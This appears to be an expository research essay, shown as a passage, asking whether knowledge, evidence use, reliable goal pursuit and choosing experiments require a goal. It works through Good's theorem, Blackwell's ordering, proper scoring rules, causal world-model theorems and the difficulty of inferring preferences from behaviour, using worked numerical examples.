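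It is less clear whether the selection must actually have happened. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski considers gas particles that briefly happen to form "1+1=2", and "Swampman", a person who forms by chance in a swamp. If meaning depends on history, the gas pattern means nothing, and neither do Swampman's first thoughts, though his brain would soon start correcting them as he looked around. If meaning depends only on present structure, both are meaningful, and so is a textbook formed by chance in space dust. Demski treats this largely as a choice between definitions and draws no firm conclusion.

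How a message came about seems to matter more for knowledge than for meaning. Chance would produce "1+1=3" as readily as "1+1=2", so someone who found a message in the gas would have no reason to trust it. A commenter similarly argues that textbooks formed at random would mostly contain false statements. An accident can produce a true sentence, but we can't rely on such sentences unless some process favours true ones over false ones.

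### Tree rings, a camera, a genome and a base model

In dry regions, trees generally grow wider rings in wetter years, so researchers can estimate past rainfall from a trunk. Tree rings therefore pass the mutual information test, and arguably also Popper's test of being readable. But no process selected ring width because it matched rainfall. If insect damage causes a tree to grow a narrow ring in a wet year, the tree hasn't made a mistake, but a researcher who infers a drought from the ring has. On the function-based view, the rings are evidence, and knowledge appears only when someone checks many trees against each other and builds a rainfall record from them.

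A camera that somebody forgets to switch off is different, because its designers intended it to take accurate pictures and chose its lens and sensor accordingly. A frame with the wrong colours is inaccurate by that standard. The camera can therefore record a room accurately without anyone intending to record that room. It records patterns of light. If a burglar walks past, the footage shows the burglar, but nothing in an ordinary camera has the function of telling burglars from residents.

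A genome can contain a record that nobody designed. Snowshoe hares turn white as the days shorten, which hides them from predators in the snow. Hares whose coats changed at the wrong time were easier to catch, so selection brought the inherited timing into line with the usual arrival of snow. If the snow comes late, the timing is wrong and a white hare stands out against brown ground. Selection favors traits that help animals survive and reproduce, and it made this timing accurate because the hares' survival depended on matching the seasons. Where a mismatch does no harm, or a false alarm does little, we should expect the genome's record to be much less accurate.

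Training selects a base model for matching human writing, so by Demski's definition the model's probabilities are about human writing. Demski traces this optimisation from the model back to the training algorithm, then to its designer, and then to evolution. None of these steps requires the model to intend to be accurate.

A base model's sentences also have meanings of their own. Demski explains how a lie can have a meaning by pointing to the way a whole society keeps its words meaningful, for instance by correcting people who misuse them. The same explanation applies to a model's sentences. If a model writes that a herb cures malaria, the sentence is about malaria because English speakers use the word "malaria" for that disease. The sentence can therefore be false even if the model's probabilities match human writing perfectly.

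Some states inside the model may be about more than text. If tracking the positions of chess pieces helps the model predict the next move in a written record of a game, training will tend to favour an internal state that tracks them. Under a function-based theory, this state could then count as representing those positions.

Selection can also produce true explanations, but only if it tests what happens when something changes. A program that generates random rules about fire and keeps those that predict well will discard "smoke means fire" if its tests include a smoke machine. The program can do this without intending to explain anything, though someone or something has to include that test.

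### Must the process care about something?

Gordon Worley, in a comment on the literature review by Shimi and colleagues, claimed that any process that produces information must optimise for something. He argues that feedback produces information, that feedback is a kind of optimisation, and that a finite process can't optimise for everything, so it must "care about" something in particular. Worley doesn't mean conscious caring, and he allows that what a process cares about may be too vague or incoherent to write down as a utility function.

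Tree rings are a counterexample to the first step of Worley's argument. A tree regulates its growth through feedback, but no feedback corrects the rings when they fail to match the rainfall, so the information about rainfall is a by-product. His argument works better for processes that accumulate knowledge by selection, because selection needs a criterion. In the plant example, if harmful changes survived as often as helpful ones, about half the traits would stay wrong.

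A system can apply a criterion without having a goal of its own. A sieve keeps large pebbles and lets small ones through, so the size of its holes is a criterion. But it would sort them the same way if someone started throwing the large pebbles away, so it isn't steering towards a collection of large pebbles.

Natural selection is a harder case because a population responds to the effects of its traits: if white coats began to reduce hares' chances of survival, white coats would become rarer. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with the process that designed it as an agent, and by the same reasoning we could perhaps count a population together with natural selection as an agent. That combined system still wouldn't meet the formal test of intention, which requires beliefs about what would happen otherwise. The goal wouldn't belong to the genome either, since the genome contains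 the same record when stored in a laboratory freezer.

Worley therefore seems right that selection needs a standard, but the standard may be in the environment, a designer's plans or a training algorithm, and it doesn't have to refer to any outcome in the world. Suppose a second program checks Popper's logarithms by recalculating each one and correcting any mistake. It selects for accuracy, and it would make the same corrections even if the books were going to be destroyed right after printing.

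## Does using information well require a goal?

A process without intentions can build an accurate record, but somebody or something still has to use it. Decision theorists have worked out how much information is worth to a person who uses it to make a choice. They assume that this person has a goal, which is a preference for some outcomes in the world over others, and they write it as a utility function.

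### Looking before deciding

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer published in 1957. Suppose we are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Its probability of winning is different if we consider only that the champion jockey will ride it than if we also consider many other facts about the race. On the theory Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct, because each follows from its own evidence. The puzzle is why we should bet using the probability based on more evidence.

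In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Others had anticipated him, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note from the 1920s and the logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931. One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, when the trip will be wasted unless the weather is fine.

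Suppose there is a 50% chance of fine weather, the photographs are worth £100, and a wasted trip costs £60. The photographer expects to gain £20 by going and nothing by staying at home. Now suppose a free forecast is right 80% of the time, whether the day turns out fine or wet. If the photographer goes only when the forecast is for fine weather, the expected gain rises to £34.

For the general proof, let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of action $j$ if hypothesis $i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of looking. The contribution to expected utility from taking action $j$ after result $k$ is

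$$f(j,k)=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each result separately. Someone who decides now has to pick one action for all of them. Good's theorem is the inequality

$$\sum_k\max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k f(j,k).$$

The inequality holds because a person who looks first can still take the same action whatever the result, and so can't expect to do worse. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best after every possible result. This is true for the photographer if the forecast is right only 60% of the time. When it predicts rain, there is still a 40% chance of fine weather and the trip is worth £4 on average, so the photographer goes anyway and the forecast is worth nothing.

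But if a wasted trip cost £80, the same forecast would raise the expected gain from £10 to £14. So the value of the evidence depends on the utility function as well as the evidence. A photographer who enjoyed the trip equally in any weather would gain nothing even from a perfect forecast.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change what we observe. Costello breaks this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Decision-makers must also be certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and then choose the best action. If a captor is about to tamper with your brain so that you believe the opposite of whatever you see, it may be better not to look.

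*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence, where an observation only makes a claim more probable, using an updating rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Skyrms went further and showed that the result holds for almost any kind of observation, as long as your present probabilities equal the average of those you expect to have afterwards.

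The theorem does fail under evidential decision theory, which values an action by how good it would be to learn that you had taken it. Suppose you can take one or both of two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is closed, and a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in it only if she expected you to take it alone. She offers you a look inside the closed box. An evidential decision theorist would presumably refuse, because anyone who looks will then take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

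### Which test is better?

Good compared looking with not looking, but we often have to choose between two sources of information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, treated one experiment as more informative than another if it is at least as good for every decision problem. We can't check infinitely many decision problems one by one, but Blackwell found an equivalent condition that we can check, and proved the equivalence for cases with two possible states of the world. Other statisticians extended the proof to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

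We can recommend one source over another without knowing the user's goal if the worse source is a garbled copy of the better one. To garble a source, we alter its output at random, by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the true state. For example, reversing the photographer's 80% forecast one time in three turns it into a 60% forecast, since $0.8\times\tfrac23+0.2\times\tfrac13=0.6$. Anyone who has the better forecast could produce the worse one from it, so the better one is at least as useful whatever the photographer wants. Conversely, if neither source is a garbled copy of the other, each is the better choice for some decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) notes that this converse is much harder to prove.

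A small example shows what this means in practice. A state is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Test A reveals whether it is 1, and test B reveals whether it is 3. Both tests provide the same amount of information about the state:

$$\tfrac13\log_2 3+\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac32\approx0.918\text{ bits}.$$

Neither is a garbled copy of the other. Test B gives the same result for states 1 and 2, so no processing of that result could tell us which of the two we are in. The chance of guessing correctly depends on the question:

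| Question | No test | Test A | Test B | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it 1? | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Is it 3? | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it 2? | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Which of the three is it? | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

If we have to guess whether the state is 1, test A makes us certain and test B doesn't help. If we have to guess whether it is 3, the reverse is true. If we have to guess whether it is 2, neither test helps alone, but together they make us certain.

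A source that provides more information can be less useful for a particular decision. In one of Rauh's examples, one source provides about 0.66 bits about the state and another provides about 0.31 bits, but an agent gets its reward three-eighths of the time using the first and half the time using the second. The first source is good at identifying a state in which the agent gets nothing whatever it does, so much of its information is irrelevant to the decision.

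*Weighted Garbling* describes Blackwell's ordering as demanding, and it leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. So in many cases, we can't say which source is better until someone specifies what the information is for. The system that processes the information doesn't have to specify this itself. A laboratory can run test A because a doctor asked whether the state is 1, and its equipment can do the processing without any information about why the doctor asked.

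### Updating without a preference

The strongest reason to think that using information well doesn't require a goal is that Bayes's rule doesn't include goals. If test B shows that the state isn't 3, the probability that it is 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The calculation is the same whether someone hopes or dreads that the state is 1, and a person who let hope influence the answer would be using the information badly.

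The resulting probability can be useful even when it doesn't change a particular guess. Test B didn't improve our chances of correctly guessing whether the state is 1, but it improved our forecast. We can measure this with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Without a test, the best forecast is 1/3, with an expected score of 0.222. Test B lowers the expected score to 0.167. If someone offered us a bet worth taking only when the chance of state 1 is above 40%, we could use test B to decide whether to take it.

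Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail for AI agents with a similar division of labour. A predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the system then allows or blocks the action according to people's tolerance for risk, which does not affect the estimate.

In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) studied how well a forecaster can serve users without knowing their utility functions. They compared each user's results with what the user would have got from a forecaster who always announced the overall frequency of the event. They proved that doing well on a single score, such as the Brier score, doesn't guarantee that every user does well by this comparison.

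Suppose, for instance, that it never rains in the dry half of the year and rains on 45% of days in the wet half. A forecaster announces 0% in the dry half and 60% in the wet half. This gives an average Brier score of 0.135, which beats the 0.174 from announcing the yearly average of 22.5% every day. But an organiser who cancels outdoor events whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% will cancel on every day of the wet half and be wrong on 55% of those days. The organiser would have done better with the yearly average, which would never lead to a cancellation.

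Calibrated forecasts avoid this. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if forecasts are well calibrated, every user's average shortfall per day shrinks towards zero. They also found a forecasting method that gives all users this protection faster than any calibrated method can. This is good evidence that a forecaster doesn't have to share its users' goals. But while the guarantee protects users from being misled, it doesn't ensure that the forecaster has found the information they need. A forecaster could satisfy it by announcing the correct yearly average every day.

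### Is accuracy a goal?

Accuracy can be a standard for a forecaster without being its goal. We can test whether it is a goal by asking what the forecaster would do if it had other ways to get a good score. A person whose goal was to have an excellent forecasting record might move to a desert, where the weather is easier to predict. A program that only applies Bayes's rule to whatever data it receives wouldn't arrange to receive easier data, even if it could. Accuracy is only a standard for such a program, as it was for the program that corrected Popper's logarithms.

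That leaves the question of which standard to use. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that a perfect forecaster gets the best expected score under every proper scoring rule. But different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, and Waghmare and Ziegel say this is unavoidable.

For example, suppose that a river has a 2% chance of flooding each year. Ana says the chance is 0.1% and Ben says it is 7%. Their expected penalties are:

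| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| True chance (2%) | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Ana (0.1%) | 0.0200 | 0.139 |
| Ben (7%) | 0.0221 | 0.124 |

Ana does better on the Brier score, and Ben does better on the logarithmic score. Neither score depends on whether floods are good or bad. They differ in how much more they penalize being nearly certain and wrong than being moderately wrong.

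This disagreement affects decisions. Suppose a householder should buy insurance if the chance of a flood is above 1%. Ben's forecast leads to the right decision and Ana's doesn't. If insurance costs more and is worth buying only above 5%, the reverse is true. We can build any proper score for a yes-or-no event by adding up the results of decisions like these, with a weight for each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. The logarithmic score therefore favours Ben, whose forecast is more useful to people for whom small chances matter.

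The same is true of choosing between experiments. Pruss (2025), in *And one more post on comparing experiments*, asked when one experiment is better than another by every proper score, without mentioning practical decisions. The answer matches Blackwell's criterion, which compares experiments across all decision problems, because every decision problem corresponds to a proper score and vice versa. Caring only about accuracy therefore doesn't let us rank every pair of experiments. We still have to say which questions we want answered accurately and which errors matter most.

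Unlike counting every tumour case double in the tumour classifier, switching from one strictly proper score to another doesn't change the best possible output. It affects only how a system falls short of that output, but in practice every trained model falls short somewhere. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that when models have limited data or a restricted form, the choice of score can change both the fitted forecasts and the ranking of competing models. So a developer's view of which errors matter can affect the predictor's output here too.

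### Must scientists weigh the cost of mistakes?

Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements as scientists. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner said that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

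If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is $C$ times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, we maximize expected utility by accepting it only when its probability is above $C/(1+C)$. This threshold is 80% when $C=4$ and 99.9% when $C=999$.

Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to other people. One hypothesis can have many uses, and a mistake that would be disastrous in one of them may be trivial in another. If a batch of vaccine might go either to children or to laboratory animals, there is no single right threshold for accepting that it is safe, but a paediatrician and a vet can both use a 99% probability that it is.

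Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so has to judge whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. His argument seems to me too hasty in one respect, because a system can have a probability without accepting a further claim about it, just as a thermometer can read 20°C without judging that it does.

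The people who build a predictor, however, have to decide which records to throw out as faulty, when to stop collecting data and which model to use. If two pathologists disagree about a scan, someone has to decide how sure to be before labelling it a tumour. Each of these decisions can go wrong in more than one way, so Rudner's argument applies to them. It would also apply to a research agent that made such decisions itself, because the agent's instructions or training would have to set the thresholds.

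Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought they could do so for purely epistemic reasons. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), he proposed that an inquirer wants both to avoid error and to get an informative answer. These aims conflict. If the only possible states are 1, 2 and 3, "the state is 1, 2 or 3" is certainly true but uninformative. Levi's rule uses a number $q$ between 0 and 1 to represent how bold the inquirer is. Given $n$ equally informative possible answers, the inquirer rejects any answer whose probability is below $q/n$.

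Suppose the evidence gives states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An inquirer with $q=1$ rejects every state with a probability below 0.33 and concludes that the state is 1. With $q=0.5$ the cut-off is 0.17, and the inquirer concludes only that the state is 1 or 2. With $q=0.2$ the inquirer draws no conclusion. The calculation doesn't include the harm of poisoning someone, so Levi did find a way to accept hypotheses without practical values. But the evidence doesn't determine $q$, so two inquirers who care only about truth and information can still reach different conclusions from the same data.

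### When memory and computing power run out

Good's theorem covers evidence that takes no resources to obtain, and Good extended it to evidence we already have by treating a look at our own records as another observation. It is worth continuing to consult them as long as doing so takes practically no resources. A real system does need resources to store and process information, so it has to leave some out.

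Exact updating quickly becomes impossible because, as Levine explains, it can require a sum over every possible state of the world, and a hundred yes-or-no facts already allow more than $10^{30}$ states. One solution is to consider only a limited family of beliefs and adopt the member closest to the exact answer. We usually measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric, so the result can depend on the direction in which we measure it.

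Suppose the exact answer $p$ is that states 1 and 3 are equally likely and state 2 is impossible, but a simple system's belief $q$ can only be certain of one state or treat all three as equally likely. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ makes the system certain of state 1 or of state 3. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ makes it treat all three states as equally likely. Bayes's rule doesn't determine which approximation is better, because it gives only the exact answer. The better choice depends on whether false certainty would do more harm than a vague answer.

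Limited memory raises the same problem. A network might see the state but be able to store only one yes-or-no fact about it before a question arrives. It could store the result of test A or test B. Both contain 0.918 bits, so the amount of information doesn't determine which to store. If nine in ten training questions are about whether the state is 1, and the rest are about whether it is 3, storing A's result gives correct answers 97% of the time, compared with 70% for B's, so training will favour storing A's. But if the training objective counts mistakes about state 3 more than nine times as heavily as mistakes about state 1, training will favour storing B's.

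Something therefore has to determine which information is relevant, but here the data and the training objective do. The finished network would still store the same fact if its answers started to have completely different consequences.

A base model is trained to minimise its average surprise, so the value of information in training depends on how often it helps to predict text and by how much. Suppose knowing about a dangerous interaction between two drugs lowers surprise by 5 nats, but only on one token in ten million, while knowing a minor habit of comma placement lowers it by 0.01 nats on one token in twenty. The comma habit then reduces average surprise a thousand times as much. If the two are equally hard to learn and the model has room for only one, we should expect it to learn the comma habit, even though the drug interaction could kill someone. A developer who wants the model to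 learn the drug interaction instead can add more documents about it to the training data.

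## Does reliable goal pursuit require knowledge?

A forecaster can serve people without sharing their goals, but a system that pursues a goal seems to need information about the world. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved less than the title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a deterministic rule. That rule could be to do the same thing in every situation, as a doorstop does, which requires no model of the system. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks took nearly the opposite view to the theorem's title, arguing that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses.

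Two newer theorems make the question more precise. In both, "goal" means a score or outcome that the investigator knows the system is supposed to achieve, and "knowledge" means accurate information about the world that we could infer from the system's choices.

### Where the doctor switches treatments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents whose surroundings change. They measured performance by regret, the expected utility that an agent loses by not following the best policy:

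$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the changed surroundings, and $U$ is the utility. If a cure has a utility of 1, and a doctor cures 66% of patients when the best policy would cure 70%, the doctor's regret is 0.04.

Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment A cures a patient with probability 0.9 if a hidden condition is present and 0.2 if it isn't, while treatment B always cures with probability 0.5. An experimenter varies the proportion $\alpha$ of patients who have the condition, and tells the agent what it is. Treatment A then cures with probability

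$$0.9\alpha+0.2(1-\alpha)=0.2+0.7\alpha.$$

An optimal agent chooses B when the condition is rare and switches to A when $0.2+0.7\alpha=0.5$, which is at $\alpha=3/7$, or about 43%.

Now suppose that we can see the agent's choices but don't know how well A works. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be A's cure rates with and without the condition, and $b$ the cure rate of B. The switch tells us that

$$\tfrac37a_1+\tfrac47a_0=b.$$

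This single equation has three unknowns, so it doesn't determine all of them. But if we know that $b=0.5$ and $a_0=0.2$, then $a_1$ must be 0.9. An agent that thought A cured only 70% of patients with the condition would not switch to A until $\alpha=0.6$. Just before then, it would choose a treatment that cures 50% of patients over one that cures nearly 62%.

An agent with low regret can't be that far wrong. If its regret is never above 0.01, it must switch between 41.4% and 44.3%, and we would estimate $a_1$ to be between 0.88 and 0.92.

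### From choices to causes

Richens and Everitt use the same method to recover causes as well as cure rates. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to shut down a boiler without seeing any gauges. It scores 1 for shutting the boiler down when the pressure is high or leaving it on when the pressure is normal, and 0 otherwise. An engineer blocks a valve, which makes the pressure high 80% of the time, and the agent shuts the boiler down. The engineer then randomises, blocking the valve with probability $q$ and otherwise holding the pressure at normal. The chance of high pressure is now $0.8q$, so an optimal agent switches at $q=0.625$, where that chance is 0.5. Anyone who sees the switch can calculate the probability that blocking the valve causes high pressure, which is $0.5/0.625=0.8$.

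If the same procedure with the valve open gives 0.1, the valve must influence the pressure. The agent only chooses whether to shut the boiler down, yet we can infer from its choices how one thing it never observes affects another.

The general theorem covers agents that perform well under every "local" change to their surroundings. A local change fixes a variable or transforms its value by a rule that ignores the other variables. The theorem also allows random mixtures of these changes and hiding some of the agent's observations. If the agent's regret is always zero, its choices determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that influences its utility. If its regret is small, its choices determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

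Richens and Everitt assume that we know the utility function, that the agent knows which change has occurred, and that its decision doesn't alter the variables that determine its score. They also have to exclude a few finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how spread out the results are without changing their average. But *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the surroundings. The 2026 paper also considers agents that aren't told which change has occurred. These agents can rely only on their own history, so their memory must contain any information they have about the world.

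The requirement is demanding. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To do well from the start, the doctor has to know how that treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Data alone may not provide this knowledge. Records in which smoke and fire always occur together don't show which causes the other, so a system trained only on them can wrongly predict a fire when someone turns on a smoke machine. To perform reliably under changes like this, a system therefore needs the kind of information that an explanation contains.

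### Many goals in one world

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues applies to an agent given different goals in a fixed environment. The agent can see the environment's whole state and receives instructions such as "reach this state, then take that action, then return". The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities.

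To see how the proof works, imagine a robot with a lever that opens a hatch with probability 0.3. We tell the robot to do one of two things:

- press a red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open at most $k$ times
- press a blue button, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open more than $k$ times.

The robot must commit to a button before it pulls the lever. When $k=2$, "at most two" has a 38% chance and "more than two" has a 62% chance, so blue is the better choice. When $k=3$, "at most three" has a 65% chance, so red is better. We see the robot switch from blue to red at three out of ten and estimate that the hatch opens 30% of the time.

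A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. If we know only that it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot, it might switch at two, three or four. Longer instructions make the estimate more precise, because the proportion of successes varies less over a thousand pulls than over ten.

In general, let $p$ be a transition probability, $\hat p$ our estimate of it, and $n$ the largest number of sub-goals in an instruction. Let $f$ be the failure rate, which means that the agent succeeds at least $1-f$ times as often as the best possible agent. The error is then at most

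$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}.$$

For $p=0.3$ and $f=0.1$, the bound is 0.068 when $n=101$ and 0.022 when $n=1{,}001$. An agent with $f=0.9$ may fail most of the time, but the bound is still 0.065 when $n=1{,}001$. Even poor performance on very long tasks therefore requires quite accurate information.

The bound is much less informative for rare events. If $p=0.001$, $f=0.1$ and $n=1{,}001$, the error can be as large as 0.0015, so the bound allows an estimate of zero. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned that an accident happens once in a thousand attempts.

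Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but 20 states is tiny, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the method would work on an agent that browses the web.

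The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond those assumptions.

Coping with new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new surroundings. Suppose a lamp and a fan turn on together whenever a robot flips a switch. The robot can achieve any goal involving the lamp and the fan without knowing which one triggers the other. It needs that knowledge only if its surroundings might change, for example if somebody might remove the bulb.

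### What the theorems don't show

Narrow competence may require very little knowledge. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at goals for the very next step even if its choices don't limit what any transition probability could be. For example, an agent that always pulls the lever more likely to open the hatch behaves the same way whether the two levers work 60% and 30% of the time or 90% and 10%. Similarly, the thermostat keeps a room warm only until someone rewires it.

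The theorems show that a competent system's policy contains enough information for us to construct a model, but not that the system has a model inside it that it uses to plan. A gigantic printed table could list the best move for every goal and every history. We could calculate the transition probabilities from it, although no entry states them and nothing in the table predicts a consequence. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show how an agent uses the information, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Finding a model in the system's internal activity requires other methods, like those used to decode maps from a language model.

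The theorems show that broad competence implies knowledge, but they don't show that knowledge requires goals. A weather model can contain good estimates of how one state of the atmosphere leads to another without trying to bring about any particular state. Richens and Everitt describe a clearer case, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network learned an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predictions changed to match the altered board. Training the network to predict moves was enough to produce the representation, without any training to win.

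The 2024 theorem doesn't require a goal in the strict sense of something the system steers towards. It covers classifiers, whose utility is the accuracy of their labels. The boiler agent is effectively a classifier too, because it is scored on whether its decision matches the pressure, which it can't influence. Such a system must have causal information because it has to keep giving right answers when the world changes.

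A goal does explain what the information is for. Richens and Everitt also proved that a causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any utility function that depends on the variables in the model, so the same model of the boiler could help someone prevent an explosion or cause one.

### Can we infer goals and beliefs together?

Both proofs assume we already know the doctor's goal. Without it, we can infer much less from the doctor's choices. The doctor who switches to treatment A at 3/7 may want to cure patients and have accurate beliefs about the treatments. But suppose another doctor wants patients to stay ill, and wrongly believes that A cures 10% of those with the condition and 80% of those without it. This doctor thinks A's cure rate is $0.8-0.7\alpha$, and chooses A when that is below 50%. This happens when $\alpha$ is above 3/7, so the two doctors make the same choice for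 every value of $\alpha$.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this problem. They split behaviour into a reward function, which represents what someone wants, and a "planner", which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so a false belief about the environment counts as part of the planner. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because we can always define a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward.

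We might hope to rule out silly explanations by preferring simple ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the silliest explanations are among the simplest. They construct three that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing in particular and just follows the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward for each action in the policy and greedily takes it.
- The person gets a penalty for each action in the policy and always makes the worst possible choice.

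Each of these takes little more information to describe than the policy itself. A sensible explanation also has to identify which actions were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to make the explanation longer. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner gives another explanation of about the same length. For example, "she wants to win at chess and plays well" becomes "she wants to lose at chess and is bad at losing".

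This limits what a penalty for complicated utility functions can achieve. The penalty can favour "win" over a list of moves, but it can't distinguish a goal of winning from a goal of losing unless we also assume something about the player's competence. The results of maximum entropy goal-directedness depend partly on the assumption that a planner's choices become more random as its skill falls.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses the result, compares it with physics, where we can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. With preferences, the choice matters when we try to help someone. An assistant who wrongly concludes that the chess player wants to lose will predict her moves perfectly but give her bad advice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function compatible with the person's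 behaviour gives that policy at least half the maximum possible regret.

In practice we rely on extra assumptions. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm recovers an agent's beliefs, even false ones, if we assume that the agent competently pursues a known goal given what it believes. We could then infer the mistaken map of Levine's pizza drone from where it flies. If we know the beliefs instead, we can often infer the goal.

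If we assume that people learn from evidence, we could tell the two doctors apart by showing them the true cure rates. The doctor who wants cures would carry on as before, and the doctor who wants patients to stay ill would start choosing the opposite treatment. But a doctor who wants patients to stay ill and misreads every statistic would also carry on as before. That explanation fits the behaviour perfectly well, though we would probably dismiss it as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this judgement comes from assumptions people share about how minds work.

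## Does choosing what to investigate require a goal?

A doctor who doesn't know how well a treatment works has to find out, but no person or system can investigate everything. Something has to determine what a system investigates next. It could be a goal in the strict sense, but a fixed rule or a coin toss is sometimes enough.

### What choosing saves

Suppose a liquid turns blue above some concentration between 0 and 1, and a chemist wants to find that threshold to within 1/1000. Testing 0.5 rules out half the range, whatever the result. If the chemist keeps testing the middle of what remains, ten tests narrow the range to 1/1024. Testing concentrations at random is much slower. A thousand random tests leave a gap around the threshold that is about 2/1000 wide on average, so a guess in the middle of the gap is off by at most about 1/1000.

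*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes the gain from choosing tests as an exponential speed-up. Making the answer a thousand times more precise takes a thousand times as many tests if they are random, but only ten more if each is chosen to halve the remaining range. The comparison assumes that every test result is correct. A single wrong result can send the search into the wrong half of the range.

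Choosing helps much less with some questions. Suppose the liquid turns blue only between 0.412 and 0.413. A failed test at 0.5 doesn't show which way to go, so the chemist may need hundreds of tests to find any concentration that works. After that, halving quickly finds both edges. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) uses intervals like this to show how much it can help a learner to ask for counterexamples. The learner proposes "it never turns blue", and a helper supplies a concentration that does turn it blue, if there is one.

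A program can run the halving search without having a goal. Its rule is to test the middle of the remaining range, and it would follow the same rule even if the laboratory planned to throw the answer away.

### Which gene controls the other?

Some questions can't be answered by observation alone. Suppose two genes, A and B, are each active in half of all cells, and their states match in 80% of cells. A might control B, or B might control A. Both theories predict the same proportions, so observing a million more cells wouldn't help us choose between them.

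An experimenter who can switch A on or off can find out which one controls the other by tossing a coin to set A's state. If A controls B, their states will still match 80% of the time. If B controls A, they will match only 50% of the time, because the coin toss stops B from affecting A.

*Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (2012) notes that observation without intervention can reveal the direction of causation if effects are proportional to their causes and the random disturbances don't follow a bell curve. But this depends on knowing that the system meets these conditions.

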